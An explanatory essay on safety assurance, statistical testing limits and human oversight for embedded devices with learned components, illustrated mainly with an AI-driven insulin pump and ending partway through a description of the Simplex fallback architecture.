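# Safety assurance and human oversight when AI makes operational decisions in embedded and connected devices

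## Devices that make their own decisions, and what safety assurance means

A closed-loop insulin pump automatically sets insulin doses for a person with diabetes, usually type 1, in which the body makes almost no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends a reading about every five minutes. Software in the pump or a connected phone predicts the glucose level and calculates the insulin needed to bring it into the target range. A small motor then pushes that amount through a tube inserted under the skin. The cycle runs about 288 times a day. With most such pumps, the user still tells the pump about meals and confirms the larger doses for them, but the pump makes the small adjustments in between without anyone's approval.

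Insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours after it enters the body, and a delivered dose cannot be removed. If the dose was too large, the pump can withhold the next one and the user can eat sugar, but little else can be done. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and occasionally death. Too little for too long leads to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill.

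Embedded devices are machines with a computer built in for a fixed job. The pump is one of many whose software now acts on the physical world by itself. Vehicles brake, cooling plants change valve settings, and industrial controllers regulate motors. Safety assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the risk of such a device is acceptable in a stated use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. By this definition, a device is safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that context. No device has zero risk. A pump should also be compared with dosing by hand, since people make mistakes too.

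### The basic terms, applied to the pump

Many pump makers write the dosing rule as formulas. Engineers could instead fit the glucose predictor to several years of patients' records. The predictor would then be a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An operational decision is a choice by the device that changes the physical world, which for the pump means each dose.

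A hazard is a state of the device and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as insulin delivery while glucose is already low and falling. A wrong prediction can cause this hazard but is not itself a hazard. A sensor that reads too high can also cause it.

A safe state is a condition the device can enter and stay in for a stated time without causing harm. The time matters for the insulin pump because stopping delivery protects against low glucose and usually does no harm for an hour or so, but after many hours the lack of insulin becomes the hazard. A fail-safe device enters its safe state on a fault, as a factory press stops when someone opens the guard. A fail-operational device keeps working, perhaps with reduced function. A pump that loses its sensor needs some fail-operational behavior, and pumps commonly revert to a background rate that the user and clinician programmed in advance.

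The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the device is meant to work and its maker claims it is safe. For a pump, it might cover an age range, certain insulins and certain sensors, and exclude pregnancy. A domain described this broadly gives little guidance to whoever builds the predictor. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, address the same problem in an electric motor, where a neural network estimates the rotor's position in place of a physical sensor. They refine the domain step by step, turning limits on torque and speed for the whole system into limits on noise in the network's current and voltage inputs. The pump's equivalent would be a rule such as "readings no more than ten minutes old", which software can check in every cycle.

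Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers used to train and test a component and the data it meets in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes:

- The training data cover part of the operating domain thinly. A predictor fitted mostly to office workers then meets a marathon runner.
- The training data come from simulation, and simulated patients are simpler than real ones.
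- Cases that were rare in training become common in use, as when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging model from a university hospital. Fitting methods achieve a low average error partly by accepting more error on rare cases, so the error rate rises.

The marathon runner may be an adult with type 1 diabetes who uses the right sensor and the right insulin, so distribution shift can occur well inside the operating domain. Checking that the device is within its domain will not necessarily catch it.

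### How conventional functional safety works

Engineers had a method for assuring the safety of software in dangerous machines long before those machines used learned components, and its record is good. The National Academies committee cites commercial jets, which had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

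The method is called functional safety, and it covers the part of a machine's safety that depends on automatic functions working correctly. It starts with hazard analysis, in which a team lists the ways the device could do harm and their causes. The team rates each hazard by likelihood and severity, chooses a measure against it, and writes that measure as a requirement. Developers build to the requirements. Testers then check whether the device meets the requirements (verification) and whether they were the right ones for its purpose (validation). Monitoring continues while the device is in service, and any change to the device requires new documentation and checks.

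An insulin pump can harm a patient by delivering insulin when glucose is low. A safety requirement might be that the pump stops delivery within one cycle of a reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre, a common threshold for hypoglycaemia. A software requirement then specifies the input, the comparison and the output. A programmer writes a few lines of code to implement it, and a tester feeds in readings of 71, 70 and 69 and checks the motor command. An assessor can follow the links from the hazard to those lines, or from any line back to the requirement it implements. Engineers call this traceability, and they use it to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for.

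IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with higher levels for functions that need more rigour. A safety function brings the device to a safe state or keeps it there. The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. For functions that work continuously or very often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

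| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off valve, has a limit on failures per demand instead. At SIL 1 it may fail at most once in ten demands, and at SIL 4 at most once in ten thousand.

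Pump makers work under medical-device standards that do not use these levels, but the bands are still a useful scale. The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, 100,000 pumps in constant use would have about 88 dangerous failures a year.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a committee draft of the standard's third edition, sets the lowest target for a single system at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. IEC considers this the limit of what relatively complex programmable systems can currently achieve. The second edition (IEC, 2010) is still the published version, and voting on the third closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

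These figures are less like measurements than they appear. Manufacturers can count random hardware failures, and Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to the related standard for machinery, explicitly applies the bands for SIL 1 to 3 to those failures. Software does not wear out, but any mistake in it is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. IEC concedes in its draft that the probability of such systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, yet it allows developers who have met every requirement of the standard to claim the target rate. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, sets no failure-rate targets for software, as Scholz and colleagues point out, and instead prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, automated code analysis and deliberate fault injection.

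For ordinary software, an integrity level is largely a claim about how people built and checked the software. The claim is reasonable as long as careful work produces few dangerous mistakes. But that work depends on having a written requirement and code that a reader can compare with it.

### Where a learned component breaks the trace

A trained network that predicts glucose half an hour ahead could replace part of the pump's hand-written code. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in the network until the error on the training records is small. The same numbers contribute to every prediction, so no particular lines of code carry out the requirement "predict a fall after exercise". The National Academies committee argues that a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written functional specification.

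That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two known cases should produce an output between the two known answers. The committee considers smoothness hard to achieve for some learning algorithms.

This makes verification harder. A low error on the training records does not guarantee a low error on new ones. Statistical bounds exist, but the committee notes that they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Engineers also cannot find the gaps by inspecting the network's internals. A component may even do well in tests for the wrong reason. The committee describes a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Similarly, if the volunteers in a glucose predictor's training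 data mostly exercised in the early evening, it might learn to predict a fall in glucose at six o'clock whether or not the wearer has moved.

The National Academies committee contrasts the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly require. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because accuracy is measured per picture and the safety figure usually counts dangerous failures per hour. As a rough conversion, if the pump made 12 predictions an hour and 3 per cent were badly wrong, it would make a bad prediction about every three hours. Most would do no harm, because the next reading corrects them. But to keep dangerous failures down to 10⁻⁷ per hour, all but one in 3.6 million of those bad predictions would have to be harmless or be caught by another safeguard. Better training alone is very unlikely to close that gap.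 The committee likewise concludes that designers must get the low failure rate from the system around the learned component, for instance from additional sensors and fault detection.

The committee argues mainly from camera vision, where nobody knows how to define a car in terms of pixels. The pump is an easier case because its inputs are few and have units, and an engineer can set a maximum dose for any given reading. The motor is similar. Scholz and colleagues started from a permitted deviation of 2 per cent in motor speed, simulated how errors in the rotor estimate would affect it, and chose a conservative tolerance of 3 degrees for the network's output. Reviewers can therefore trace the system's requirement as far as the network's output, but not through the network itself. The robustness criterion requires at least 95 per cent of estimates to stay within tolerance when the inputs are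 disturbed, and no reviewer can identify the part of the network responsible for the estimates that don't.

Functional safety was developed to deal with equipment failures, but a learned predictor can produce a harmful dose even when every part of the pump is working as designed.

### What embedding and connection add

A learned component in a pump or a brake controller has to run on a small computer. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, space, timing and power as constraints that vehicle computers must meet at the same time, and warns that large models may overrun their deadlines. A correct braking command that arrives late is a dangerous failure. For scale, one network described in the paper, which looks for intruders in a car's internal message traffic, occupies 1.4 megabytes and produces an answer in 193 microseconds.

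Engineers usually train a network with high-precision numbers and then convert it to a coarser format to fit the chip, so the network in the device differs slightly from the one they tested on a workstation. Scholz and colleagues treat each step of the conversion as a source of error and require the total error to stay within 1 degree of rotor position, or about 0.017 in the network's outputs. In their trial, more than 95 per cent of the differences were below 0.005. That is reassuring for normal conditions, but they recommend a further margin for noisy inputs, and they assumed that the final code-generation step was correct.

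Connecting a device adds hazards. The link between sensor and pump can drop, leaving the software to work from an old reading or none. If a nurse or a control room supervises the device remotely, that supervision stops when the link drops. Connections also give attackers a way in. Ranjbar and colleagues describe a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee that gave the attackers control of critical functions. Encryption helps, but it takes processor time and can make a small controller miss deadlines.

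Makers can change a connected device after they have sold it. An update may quickly remove a known danger, but it also replaces the software for which the maker had gathered safety evidence. Scholz and colleagues hold that every update to a model must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions. With hand-written code, an engineer can often work out which requirements a changed line affects. Retraining may alter all the numbers in a network at once, which makes it much harder to tell which old test results still apply.

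The last peculiarity is that every pump of a given model runs the same software. Engineers usually duplicate unreliable parts, which works when the parts fail independently. If two channels each fail independently on one demand in 1,000, both will fail together on one in a million. To allow for shared causes, reliability engineers estimate β, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect both channels at once. If p is the probability that one channel fails, the probability that both do is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the probability if failures were independent. Two copies of the same network with the same input have a β close to 1, so the second copy adds almost no protection. IEC is adding requirements on such common cause failures to the hardware part of its standard.

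When devices in a fleet share a cause of failure, many can fail at once. If the 88 dangerous failures a year in the earlier example were independent, the manufacturer would receive a report about every four days and might notice a pattern early. A flaw in the shared model could stay hidden for months and then affect thousands of users within hours, perhaps when a new batch of sensors reads slightly high. The average failure rate per hour could still be the same as with independent failures. An advantage of identical copies is that once engineers understand a failure in one pump, they can correct all of them with a single update.

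### Who approves the action, and what the component does

A device's actions can involve three levels of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the device takes it. With a human on the loop, the device acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With no human, the device acts and nobody can intervene in time.

A single pump can pass through all three in a day. The user confirms the dose for lunch, so she is in the loop. During the afternoon the pump adjusts itself while she glances at the display occasionally, which puts her on the loop. At night she is asleep, so effectively no human is overseeing the pump until an alarm wakes her. The levels of driving automation defined by the engineering society SAE International include a similar mixture. As the National Academies committee summarises them, a Level 2 driver must stay engaged throughout,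 a Level 3 driver may disengage but must take over on request, and a Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within its operating domain. Speed also limits human oversight, because nobody can approve the individual commands of a motor controller that corrects itself many times a second.

A person's presence does not necessarily make the device safer. The National Academies committee observes that people both create and prevent harm, and that a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss the signs of danger and do the wrong thing. The standards offer limited help with this. In its draft, IEC accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but does not consider the related human-factors requirements in detail.

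The learned component's role also matters. It may only advise, as when an app suggests a dose for a meal and the user decides. It may act, as when the predictor sets the background dose and a hand-written rule cuts off delivery at low glucose. Or it may perform a safety function, as it would if the predictor also decided when to cut off delivery. When a hand-written rule controls the cut-off, engineers can assign the integrity level to that rule and build it in the conventional way, with full traceability. If the learned component controls the cut-off, it has to meet the integrity level itself, and the difficulties with traceability apply in full. According to the National Academies committee, some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. Advising is the least risky of these roles only if the user actually judges each suggestion, and a user who has accepted several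 hundred good ones may well accept the next without checking it.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can inform the decision to let a learned component act. Statistical theory relates the amount of failure-free testing to the failure rate a maker can justifiably claim, and helps to show how little testing establishes about situations the device has not encountered. Design and mathematical proof address whether the device stays within safe limits even when the learned component is wrong. Many designs rely on a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the learned component can still be trusted, and experiments measure how often such monitors raise timely alarms and how often they raise needless ones. Device trials and field records show what happened to actual users, mostly under ordinary conditions. For a device with a human on the loop, the evidence must also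 include studies of whether people who supervise automation notice failures and respond correctly. Incident investigators reconstruct failures that all the other checks missed. A safety case combines the evidence into a structured argument that the device is acceptably safe for a stated use, including whatever authority a person is to keep over its actions.

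## What testing can show about situations the device has not met

The most direct way to learn how often a device fails is to run it and count the failures. When dangerous failures are rare, the count will usually be zero. For example, a pump that fails once in ten years and one that fails once in a thousand years will probably both run for a month without failing. A test with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, and the longer the test, the lower that limit.

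### The rule of three

Suppose each trial of a device fails with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is therefore where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular device has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. That claim would also require some judgement, made before the test, about how likely the device is to fail.

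For a device that runs continuously, the rule of three applies to hours of operation instead of trials. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Demonstrating this would require 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years for a single pump. A six-month trial with 500 volunteers provides only 250 years of use. If no dangerous failures occur, the trial rules out rates above about one in 83 years, which is still about 140 times the target.

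A fleet of 100,000 pumps would accumulate the 3 × 10⁸ hours in 125 days, but it would expose its users to the risk being tested. The test is also hard to pass. If the pumps exactly met the target, the fleet would have three dangerous failures on average and only a one-in-twenty chance of having none. Pumps with a tenth of the target failure rate would pass about three times in four. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Testing many pumps for a few months is also not equivalent to testing a few pumps for many years, because no pump in the fleet would have run through both a summer and a winter.

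### Classic results on very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways engineers might avoid such test times. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were considering flight controls with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this limit ran at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

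Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may not avoid the wait. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

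Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, the combined system would fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, provided the failures are independent. If they are not, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot confirm independence when failure rates are very low. If joint failures happen at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing will most likely show none.

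Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their flight target would take 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years. They expected few real-time systems to qualify, partly because someone must also check whether each answer is right. An insulin pump comes fairly close to qualifying because it receives only 12 inputs an hour. The 3 × 10⁸ hours amount to 3.6 billion cycles, which a computer running one cycle per millisecond would finish in six weeks. The inputs would have to come from simulated patients, though, so the limit would apply only to them. For a pump, making the test inputs resemble those in use may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the amount of testing.

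Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. For an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a year without failure justifies even odds on a second year. An observer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million hours without failure must more or less believe before testing that the program will run that long.

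Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because frequent faults show up first, and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose by a factor of almost 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

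Very strict targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a critical aircraft system has a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Standards bodies have recognised that such targets are hard to verify by testing, but have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

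Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need such high reliability. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Under the rule of three, testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running 30,000 demands without a failure. A pump maker could test a low-glucose cut-off on a bench with 30,000 simulated falls in glucose in a reasonable time.

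*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same statistics to cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die, and the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

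More frequent harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would match their rate. Test driving can therefore provide fairly good evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about deaths, and a good crash record does not establish the death rate.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles from RAND (where Kalra and Paddock worked), Mobileye and Volvo because they used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The correction is fair for calculations with few crashes, but Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact binomial formula, and they restrict the normal approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. Because fatal crashes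 are rare, the miles needed remain very large even with better small-number statistics.

### What evidence from before the test can add

All these figures use only the test record. A maker usually knows more, such as how engineers designed the device and how earlier models performed, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor first expresses her belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then updates it with the results. It is very hard to justify a whole distribution over rates around 10⁻⁹, and the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape.

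Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this problem. The assessor commits herself to only one or two statements, for instance that she is 90 per cent sure the failure rate is at or below some low value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures, this prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above the target rate r. A device there would be unacceptable, but only barely, so a clean record does least to rule it out. With prior confidence θ and t hours without a failure, the confidence that the device meets the target is at least

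θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt)).

For a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and ε = 10⁻⁹, this gives the following test times for 95 per cent confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Hours without a failure | Days for 100,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 136 |
| 80% | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 72 |
| 90% | 0.8 × 10⁸ | 35 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The method helps most when the earlier evidence is already nearly sufficient. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence saves no time compared with the 125 days required by the rule of three, though her conclusion is a direct probability about this device. One who starts at 90 per cent saves about three quarters of the test, and one who starts at 95 per cent already has the required confidence and needs no test.

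A prior of 90 per cent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes in eight projects give 90 per cent. But the maker would have to know that each of the eight products had achieved 10⁻⁹, which would take even more operating experience than the test she hoped to shorten. Proof could also support a high prior. A short hand-written cut-off rule might contain no faults, and an assessor could reasonably give that possibility some weight, but she could hardly do the same for a learned predictor with a known error rate.

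The method makes worst-case assumptions about anything the assessor does not specify, but it accepts her stated beliefs as correct. If her 90 per cent is too high, the result is also too high. After a failure, she must also state the lowest failure rate she considers possible. Otherwise, the worst-case prior could describe a device so reliable that the failure was almost impossible, and her confidence would fall sharply. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that future use resembles the test.

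### How an average hides a rare situation

A device has different failure rates in different situations, and the overall rate is their average, weighted by frequency. If a pump spends a fraction fᵢ of its hours in situation type i and has rᵢ dangerous failures per hour there, the overall rate is

R = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ + …

Multiplying each term by the severity of the harm gives the risk. The example below has only two situation types and omits severity.

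| Situation | Failures per hour | Share of hours in the test | Contribution | Share of hours in later use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.99% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Long exercise | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Overall | | | 10⁻⁸ | | about 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the test this pump exactly meets the target of 10⁻⁸, although it is 10,000 times more dangerous during long exercise. If the maker sells it to a sportier group, the overall rate rises fiftyfold with no change to the software. A user who spends 5 per cent of her hours on long runs faces a still higher risk, with about a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous failure each year.

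A general test is unlikely to reveal the problem. A million hours of mixed use include about 100 hours of long exercise, and the chance of a failure during those hours is one in 200. To show that the failure rate in exercise is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a tester needs 60,000 hours of exercise without a failure. It would take 600 million hours of mixed use to include that much exercise. Recruiting 200 runners for 300 hours each would provide the same evidence.

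The National Academies committee recommends this approach, in which engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each according to the harm at stake, and test each one. The committee also calls for benchmark data sets on which a component must keep risk tolerable over a range of possible scenario frequencies. This requirement is demanding. If the frequencies could be anything, R could be as high as the largest rᵢ, because every user might end up in the worst situation.

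### Estimating how often unseen situations will occur

The sum also requires a complete list of situation types, and any log of past use may omit some. Engineers can still estimate how often the device will meet a type missing from the log, using a method that Alan Turing devised for codebreaking during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a maker has logged 50,000 user-days and sorted each into a type, such as "fever with an old sensor", and 100 types appear only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next user-day will belong to an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of user-days logged. Here that is 100/50,000, or 0.2 per cent.

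This works because the next day should be new to the log about as often as a randomly chosen day in the log would be new to the rest of it. A logged day is new to the other 49,999 only if it is the sole example of its type, which is true of 100 of the 50,000 days, or 0.2 per cent.

At 0.2 per cent, one user would have an unfamiliar day every 500 days, while a fleet of 100,000 would have about 200 every day. Even if only one in a hundred of those days led to a dangerous failure, the fleet would have two such failures a day, compared with the roughly nine a year allowed by the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

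The estimate has several assumptions:

- Future days come from the same distribution as the logged ones, and the days are independent. Thirty days from one user, or a log that covers only the summer, would break this assumption.
- The types are sensibly chosen. If the maker splits them finely enough, every day is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. If it lumps them together, the estimate falls to zero.
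- Whoever sorts the log can recognise a new type. Software that forces every day into a familiar category will make the log look more complete than it is.

Finding no new types of situation in a log does not show that none exist. A maker can fix its list of types and then check a fresh log against it. If 50,000 further fleet-days contain no new type, the rule of three puts the share of fleet-days with an unseen type below about 0.006 per cent, or six in every 100,000.

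Good-Turing estimates how often unseen types will turn up, but not how many there are or how much harm they do. The number of unseen types is harder to estimate than their combined frequency, because any log could have missed a huge number of extremely rare types. The National Academies committee lists estimating the number of object classes missing from training data as an open research question.

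### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while every part works as designed, such as a camera system misreading a scene. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The areas might look like this for the pump.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an ordinary lunch | Area 2: a hot bath, which speeds up the absorption of insulin |
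| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual diet that the pump happens to handle well | Area 3: a new medicine that makes the sensor read high |

The standard calls for developers to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can address a known hazard by changing the design or restricting the operating domain, but they first have to find an unknown one. If a search finds nothing, area 3 may be small or the search may have been poor. A Good-Turing estimate covers areas 3 and 4 together and does not show how much belongs to each.

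Scenario coverage measures how much of the operating domain the tests have reached. Some testers have used neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that neuron coverage correlates only weakly with finding defects, and favours covering real-world features such as objects, their movements and the surrounding conditions. It also warns that language models, which some testers now use to write scenarios, may produce physically impossible ones. The paper is a research agenda from a workshop and contains no new experiment, so it is better evidence of where specialists think testing should go than of how well the measures it favours work.

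Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Eight factors with five values each, such as age group, activity and sensor age, make 390,625 combinations. Showing a failure probability below 1 per cent in every combination would take 300 tests without a failure for each, or 117 million in all. Testers therefore often cover only every pair of values, which takes a few dozen tests. Such a set would include a fever with an old sensor, but perhaps not a fever with an old sensor during exercise. Coverage figures also leave out any factor that nobody thought to list. The National Academies committee suggests that several teams draw up the requirements independently and compare them. Agreement is encouraging, although teams with the same training may well overlook the same things.

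Stress testing looks for failures using extreme or awkward inputs. It is an efficient way to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2, but it is much less useful for estimating the failure rate in use, which also depends on how often such inputs occur. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it would be for a mechanical part. A beam that holds twice its intended load will normally hold the intended load too, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such stress factor, because particular combinations of events trigger its failures. A glucose predictor might cope with twice the normal sensor noise and still fail on a slightly unusual curve with little noise.

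### Why a test score does not carry over to changed conditions

A tester can sometimes allow for a difference between the test and later use. Suppose no situation is more than w times as common in use as it was in the test. Each term of the sum for R can then grow by at most a factor of w, so the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 10, if a pump's failure rate in use must be no more than 10⁻⁸, the tester has to show a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ in the test, which takes ten times as much testing.

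A test score cannot limit how often a device will fail in situations that never occurred in the test. Suppose two glucose predictors give identical answers on every test input, but the test did not include a new sensor coating. With that coating, one predicts correctly and the other leads the pump to double the dose. Their test scores are the same, so no analysis of the scores can show which predictor is safe. If 0.2 per cent of days in use involve types of situation the test did not include, a device that never fails on the other days could still fail on up to 0.2 per cent of all days.

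To apply a test score to new conditions, engineers have to add an assumption. They might assume that w is small, that the predictor behaves smoothly between known cases, or that exercise lowers glucose in new users much as it did in the volunteers. Physiology gives some support to the last assumption, and a pump maker can probably justify its assumptions better than the maker of a camera system can. But the test cannot check the assumption, because all its data come from the old conditions.

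Statistical add-ons have the same limitation. Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range that should contain the true value at a stated rate, but it needs calibration data that resemble the data the device meets in use. Engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar inputs on held-back examples, but the measured error rate is valid only if those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the device will meet later. The National Academies committee concludes that nobody can check this before deployment.

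Even under familiar conditions, a good test score for the predictor does not show that the whole pump works safely. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that information and assumptions can get lost at each step from sensor to model to physical action. They conclude that a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the whole system stays within its limits or fails safely when conditions change. Their paper, too, proposes an agenda rather than reporting an experiment, but the point follows from how such systems work. A predictor with a small average error can still cause harm if its errors all fall in the same direction for several hours, because the pump keeps adding insulin.

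Once the device is in use, a maker can check some of these assumptions fairly quickly, because inputs arrive much more often than dangerous failures. In the exercise example, 100,000 connected pumps would log about 24,000 hours of long exercise on the first day, compared with the 240 expected from the test. The maker could see that the test no longer matched how the pumps were being used long before there were enough failures to estimate a new rate.

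## Fail-safe design and mathematical proof

A designer can accept that a learned component will sometimes be wrong in situations nobody tested, and limit the harm its mistakes can cause. If other parts of the pump block every dangerous dose, the predictor's error rate affects how well the pump controls glucose but not whether it is safe. The device then needs a safe state and a component that can put it in that state in time and is simple enough to check thoroughly.

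### How long a safe state stays safe

A factory press can stay stopped indefinitely. A stopped car is safe in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing, so before applying the brakes, its software has to account for where the car will stop. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its controls must keep working after a fault.

How long an insulin pump can safely stay stopped depends on the user's condition at the time. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) warn in *GlucOS* that stopping can be dangerous when glucose is already high and little insulin is still active. The safe state therefore needs a time limit and a next step. For example, a pump might stop for up to two hours, then sound an alarm and hand dosing over to the user. If the user is asleep, this works only if the alarm wakes them.

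### The Simplex architecture

In his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, an influential design for reaching a safe state in time. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

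*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unverifiable program sorts a list, and the system lets it rearrange the items but not change them. A short verified routine then checks that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the list is always sorted correctly and usually quickly.

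In a physical device, nobody may be able to determine whether a command is correct. Sha's answer is to check the state that the command would lead to. If a simple, well-understood controller could still recover from that state, the device can safely carry out the command even if it was a poor one. Each control cycle then has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A small decision module predicts the state the device would be in one step later.
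3. If the fallback controller could keep the device safe from that state onwards, the device carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

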